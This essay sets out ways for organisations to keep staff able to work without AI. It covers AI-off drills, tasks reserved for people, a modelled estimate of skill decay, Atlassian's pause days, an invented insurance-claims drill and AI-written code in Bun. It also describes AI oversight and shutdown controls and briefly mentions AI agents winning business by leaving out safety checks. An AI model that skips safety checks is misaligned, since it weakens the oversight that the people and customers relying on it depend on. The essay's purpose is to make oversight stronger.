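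OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, explains how the company contains and monitors its models from training to public release. One of the company's tools tracks the jobs that models run on its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, this tool halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. It also halts the output if the tool itself fails.

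For research, a fast stop may be all the fallback OpenAI needs, because an experiment can usually wait. But stopping a model doesn't show that people could do its work afterward. The 35 seconds also exclude the time it takes to notice a problem and decide to intervene.

An insurer that stopped its AI in 35 seconds would still have the day's claims to process. It needs to know how long it would take before its staff could process them by hand at an acceptable speed and error rate. That could take hours or days, and testing the off switch would not measure it.

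### Seventy-two hours without AI

One proposed test is whether an institution could run for 72 hours without AI, under stress and at short notice. The worked example is chemical plants, where AI advises operators on settings while separate safety systems can still shut the plant down.

| Part of the plan | What it means in a chemical plant |
|---|---|
| Triggers for switching the AI off | Its data is missing or corrupt, its adjustments make the process swing, the plant nears a shutdown limit, or staff have reason to distrust it |
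| Named authority | The operator at the controls may declare an AI emergency, and the shift supervisor decides how long the AI stays off |
| Time to safe manual control | For example, operators must have the unit stable within its limits in 30 minutes |
| Staged return | Engineers find the cause, then the AI only gives advice for a while as people run the unit and compare |

The time limit is the most useful part because operators can fail to meet it. The staged return is also sensible because it gives operators more practice and lets managers see how often operators and the AI disagree, and who is right.

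The proposal illustrates the plan with a hypothetical distillation column that operators have run with AI for three years. When they switch the AI off, they expect to stabilize the column in 15 to 30 minutes but need much longer, and a junior operator realizes that their only exposure to running it without AI was in training slides. Because the scenario is hypothetical, the delay is a prediction rather than a finding.

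No single drill length suits every organization. Monadnock Community Hospital has had to work without most of its systems for weeks, while a chemical plant could be in danger within minutes. Averaging results over three days could also hide a very bad first morning.

### Reserving some work for people

*HAIF* (Bara, 2026) proposes rules for teams that share their work with AI. The team keeps a register of every kind of task it delegates and how much freedom the AI has in each. People must do "AI-restricted" tasks without AI, either because a mistake would be too serious or because they need the practice. Whenever AI produces work that people only review, the team schedules periods in which people do that kind of work themselves. In Bara's invented example, a developer admits they haven't written a unit test, a small check on a piece of code, from scratch in three months, so the team schedules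 a round of testing by hand.

Bara gives an AI more freedom slowly and takes it away quickly. The AI needs three successful work cycles for its first promotion and eight for its last, but a critical error demotes it at once, and any team member can demote it without approval. The same approach would work for training, where a company could restore manual practice after one bad drill and reduce it only after several good ones.

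Bara has not tested the framework in the field and leaves the length and frequency of the human-only periods to each team. He expects that teams under pressure may drop the checks on people's competence first.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, suggests building the practice into the software that assigns tasks. The software would occasionally give people work that AI would otherwise do, purely to maintain their skills. Junior staff would get tasks at the edge of their ability, with AI help that gradually decreases. This could ease the learning problem that Palcuie described at Anthropic.

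If the software chose these tasks at random and somebody graded the results, a company could track its employees' skills all year without a drill. But doing one task by hand while AI handles the rest is unlike an outage, when everyone has to switch to manual work at once. The company would still need a drill to test staffing, authority and coordination.

### How much practice is enough?

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, tried to calculate how much practice people need. In their model, H is human capability on a scale from 0 to 1, and D is the share of work that people delegate. Capability changes over time as follows:

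dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The term before the minus sign represents learning, which is faster when people do more of the work themselves and nearly stops when they have little capability. The term after it represents forgetting, which grows with delegation. The constants α and β set the speeds of learning and forgetting, and ε lets people relearn slowly even from zero capability.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people with access to a very capable AI and required them to do part of their work without it:

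| Work done without AI | Capability at the end |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

With 20% mandatory practice, capability was 0.305, which is 92% higher than with none but still less than a third of full capability. Only the 40% requirement raised capability above 0.5, the level Park and colleagues treat as resilient.

All of these figures come from a model, not from measurements of workers. Park and colleagues based its forgetting rates on earlier studies, which they interpreted generously. They counted the whole fall in the Polish endoscopists' detection rate as lost skill, although lower effort or a change in patients could explain it. They also treated pilots' 38% failure rate in a simulator as a 38% loss of capability, assuming that nearly all the pilots could once do the tasks. They acknowledge that current evidence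 does not establish the model's main prediction, a sudden collapse once AI passes a certain level of ability.

The model also gives a veteran who has lost a skill the same learning speed as a beginner with the same score. People relearn a skill faster than they first learn it, so the model may underestimate how quickly veterans would recover, though not how quickly new staff who never had the skill would learn it.

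A simplified calculation shows how much the answer depends on the speeds of learning (α) and forgetting (β). If a team always delegates 80% of its work and ε is small enough to ignore, capability settles where learning and forgetting balance, at H = 1 − 4β/α. That is 0.6 if β is a tenth of α, but only 0.2 if β is a fifth of α. One day of practice a week could therefore be plenty or far too little, and a company has to measure its own staff to find out which.

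### Atlassian's day without AI

The software company Atlassian has tried something close to an AI-off drill, called *AI Play/Pause Days*, in which a team uses AI as much as possible on one day and works without it on another. About 120 people took part in the company's own experiment. On the day without AI, more than 80% felt the urge to ask it something and nearly one in four reached for it without thinking, so asking people to stop using AI evidently doesn't guarantee a day without it.

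Atlassian, which sells AI tools, designed the exercise to improve people's habits, not to test them. It announces the day in advance and collects participants' reflections, but does not measure how much work they finish or how many mistakes they make. It allows AI features that are impractical to switch off and lets people use AI when avoiding it would block necessary work.

These choices suit a workshop, but in a test they would hide dependence on AI. If a team cannot finish a necessary task without AI, the drill should record that as one of its most important findings, and Atlassian's exception would leave it out.

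### A drill for a claims team

An insurance claims team could combine the best parts of these proposals. The figures here are invented. Before the insurer had AI, its 160 assessors each handled 25 home insurance claims a day, or 4,000 in total. Eighteen months after it introduced AI, 40 assessors handle the same number. The AI reads the documents, estimates the damage from photographs and drafts a decision, which an assessor approves or changes.

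The insurer begins by writing down what it expects of the team during an outage. Within four hours of losing AI, the team must be able to handle 800 claims a day and keep that up for as long as three weeks. These must include every urgent claim, such as one from a family whose home is uninhabitable. No more than 4% of decisions may contain a serious error, such as refusing a valid claim. The other 3,200 claims a day will have to wait, so the backlog would reach 48,000 after 15 working days. Before any drill, the insurer's executives should either accept that backlog or pay for more assessors.

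A computer then draws one working day at random in March and another in September. On the morning of the drill, it picks 12 of the assessors on duty, and their manager may not replace any of them. Staff know that drills take place, but not when they will happen or who will take part. The other 28 assessors keep working with AI, so customers should hardly notice. Every second year, the whole team works by hand for a day, because a drill with 12 people cannot test whether all 40 can coordinate. Colleagues at another office use AI that day to handle the claims above the minimum.

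The drill starts when the organizers give the shift manager a report, clearly marked as part of an exercise, that the AI has been paying claims on canceled policies. They record how long it takes for someone to order the AI off, and whether that person has the authority to do it and knows how. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) recommends rehearsing for AI that gives poor output as well as for AI that is unavailable. Poor output is probably the harder case, because staff get no error message to alert them that they need to take over.

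Switching off the main assistant would leave a lot of AI running. Other software may use AI to sort mail by urgency, read invoices, score claims for fraud, transcribe phone calls or summarize search results. Before the drill, engineers should ask every supplier which features use AI and check which outside services the claims computers contact. A register like Bara's is a good start, but it may miss features a supplier added in an update.

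On the day, the 12 assessors use accounts without these features and receive claims exactly as customers sent them. The organizers check the network records, and with the staff's prior agreement they also record screens, as Shen and Tamkin did. If a feature cannot be switched off, the report lists it as a dependency that the drill did not test.

The assessors work on a random sample of the day's claims, so they cannot hold back the hard ones as some of METR's developers did. Claims they put aside count as unfinished.

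The organizers measure three things:

- **Speed.** They count the claims each assessor finishes and report the first hour separately.
- **Errors.** Two senior assessors grade every decision before the insurer pays or refuses anything. They don't know who made the decision, and they grade some decisions made with AI on the same day, in case the day's claims were unusually hard. They don't use the AI's answer as the key, because the AI may be wrong too.
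- **Diagnosis.** Each assessor's queue contains three made-up claims with a hidden problem, such as a repair invoice dated before the storm or a photograph from another customer's claim. The assessor has to say what is wrong and what to check next.

Diagnosis has to be measured separately, for the same reason that pilots' navigation does. Handling routine claims correctly doesn't show whether an assessor would notice a suspicious one. The organizers also note whom people ask for help because, as Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi warn, a team can appear well coordinated while every difficult case ends up with the same specialist.

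The shift manager can end the drill at any time, and must end it if an urgent claim waits more than two hours, the graders find serious errors in more than five of the first 50 decisions, or a storm brings more claims than the other assessors can handle. The team fails if delays or errors end the drill, but if a storm ends it, the insurer draws another day. Writing these rules down beforehand makes it harder for a manager to explain away a failure.

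The insurer held the same exercise just before it introduced AI, so it has a baseline. (An insurer without one could have its assessors redo old claims from before it had AI, with the decisions hidden, and compare the results with the old files.) The September drill produces these results:

| Measure | Before AI | September drill | Minimum standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims per assessor in a day | 25 | 22 | 20 or more |
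| Decisions with a serious error | 3% | 5% | 4% or less |
| Hidden problems diagnosed | 27 of 36 | 16 of 36 | 24 of 36 or more |

At 22 claims each, 40 assessors could handle 880 a day, more than the 800 the insurer requires, so the team would pass if speed were the only measure. The error rate is over the limit, but with only 13 mistakes in 264 decisions, the excess could be due to chance. The fall in diagnosis is much harder to attribute to chance. In a real outage, this team would probably keep up with the minimum workload but pay many claims it should have questioned.

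The insurer also needs a threshold for restoring training. It should be higher than the minimum standard, because skill keeps fading until the next drill and then until the retraining is complete:

threshold = minimum + yearly loss × (years until the next drill + years to retrain)

The assessors' speed has fallen by three claims a day in 18 months, or two a day per year. With a drill every six months and a year of retraining, the threshold is 20 + 2 × (0.5 + 1) = 23 claims a day. The September result of 22 still meets the minimum of 20 but is below the threshold, so the insurer should start retraining on speed as well.

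### When AI does more than people ever did

The insurer's 40 assessors, however skilled, cannot do the work of the 160 it used to employ. Many companies will be in this position, and some will have AI doing work that people never did, such as comparing every new photograph with every photograph from past claims. The old staffing level can't serve as a baseline for that work. Papapanagiotou and colleagues made a similar point about software at Google.

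A company can avoid this problem by basing the minimum on what its customers need during an outage rather than on what its staff once did. Many tasks can stop for a while. The insurer, for example, could go three weeks without comparing photographs and accept some extra fraud. If a task can neither stop nor return to people, the company needs a spare system or a simpler automatic rule, and it should admit that it can't reverse this part of its delegation.

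Bara instead answers the objection by arguing that people don't have to match AI at producing work as long as they can check it, which is usually easier. He acknowledges that nobody available will be able to check some of the AI's work, and recommends automated tests and formal proofs of correctness for those cases. Like Heydari, he also suggests testing reviewers with planted errors. The claims team should run this test on a separate day with the AI on, because its assessors spend most of their time reviewing the AI's drafts.

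### Code that nobody on the team wrote

Software teams may have to take over code that AI wrote. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that up to about 64 copies of Claude worked at once and translated 535,496 lines in 11 days. Sumner, who works for Bun's owner, Anthropic, estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

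Bun's team could probably take this code back more easily than most AI-written code. Sumner had Claude closely imitate the structure of the old Zig program, and he says anyone who understands that version also understands the Rust one. Gergely points out in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that the project depended on an engineer who knew the code very well and on an extremely robust set of tests. A company whose AI writes a new program from scratch has no familiar original to compare it with.

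Even for Bun, knowledge of the old code has limits. The translation introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed, and most came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently. In one case, an instruction sat inside a check. Zig ran the instruction in every version of the program, but Rust removed the whole line from the version that users receive. An engineer who knew the Zig code could easily overlook the difference. Future recruits will not know the Zig code, and they may get little practice at repairs, because Bun's automatic testing now sends the faults it finds in some parts of the program to Claude, which writes the fixes for people to review.

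The 19 faults would make good material for a drill. The organizers could put one back into a private copy of Bun and time how long it takes an engineer who did not work on the original fix to find it without AI. Another engineer could look for a fault of similar difficulty in the parts of Bun that people wrote. If faults in the AI-written code consistently took much longer to find, the company would know that it needed better documentation, simpler code or more repairs by hand. This comparison is fairer than asking engineers to rewrite half a million lines, which nobody would attempt during an outage.

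### Help from yesterday's AI

A short drill can look successful because staff are still using work that AI did before the drill began. Suppose claims arrive at a steady rate, each stays open for ten days, and AI normally prepares the file when the claim arrives. After one day without AI, 90% of the open claims still have a file that AI prepared, and after three days, 70% do. Even a 72-hour drill would end seven days before the team had to rely entirely on its own work.

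The organizers can mostly solve this problem without lengthening the drill if they remove AI-written notes and summaries from the files that the assessors receive. A single day can then resemble the second week of an outage, though without the fatigue or backlog. A drill for programmers needs a similar rule for plans, explanations and half-finished code that AI wrote beforehand.

Staff can also put off the difficult work until AI returns, so the organizers should look at what happens in the two days after the drill. If the assessors immediately ask AI to redo their decisions, they evidently didn't trust their own work.

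### Competitors who skip the drill

A company that skips drills saves money, and its customers may never notice. Tomašev and colleagues describe the same problem among AI agents, which could win business by leaving out expensive safety checks. They propose "safety floors", which are mandatory checks for certain kinds of task. A financial supervisor could set a similar floor for drills.

The drill need not reduce the insurer's output much. On a drill day, each of the 12 chosen assessors handles 22 claims instead of the usual 100. Two drills a year therefore reduce the number of claims handled by 1,872, and a full-team day every second year reduces it by another 1,560 a year on average. Together that is about 0.3% of the million claims the insurer handles in 250 working days. Planning and grading would take additional staff time, but a competitor would gain little by skipping the drill.

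Regular practice costs far more than drills. If every assessor worked without AI one day in five, average output would fall from 100 claims a day to about 84, and the insurer would need 48 assessors to do the work of 40. Park and colleagues put the productivity loss on practice days at roughly 20%, but in this example it is 78%. The more useful AI becomes, the more a day without it costs, so competition will probably push companies to cut practice long before drills become too expensive.

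A supervisor could therefore require the drill and let each insurer decide how much practice its staff need to pass. To make the results comparable, the supervisor would have to choose the date, the people tested and the hidden problems itself. Otherwise insurers, especially those with the weakest staff, would have a reason to set an easy test.
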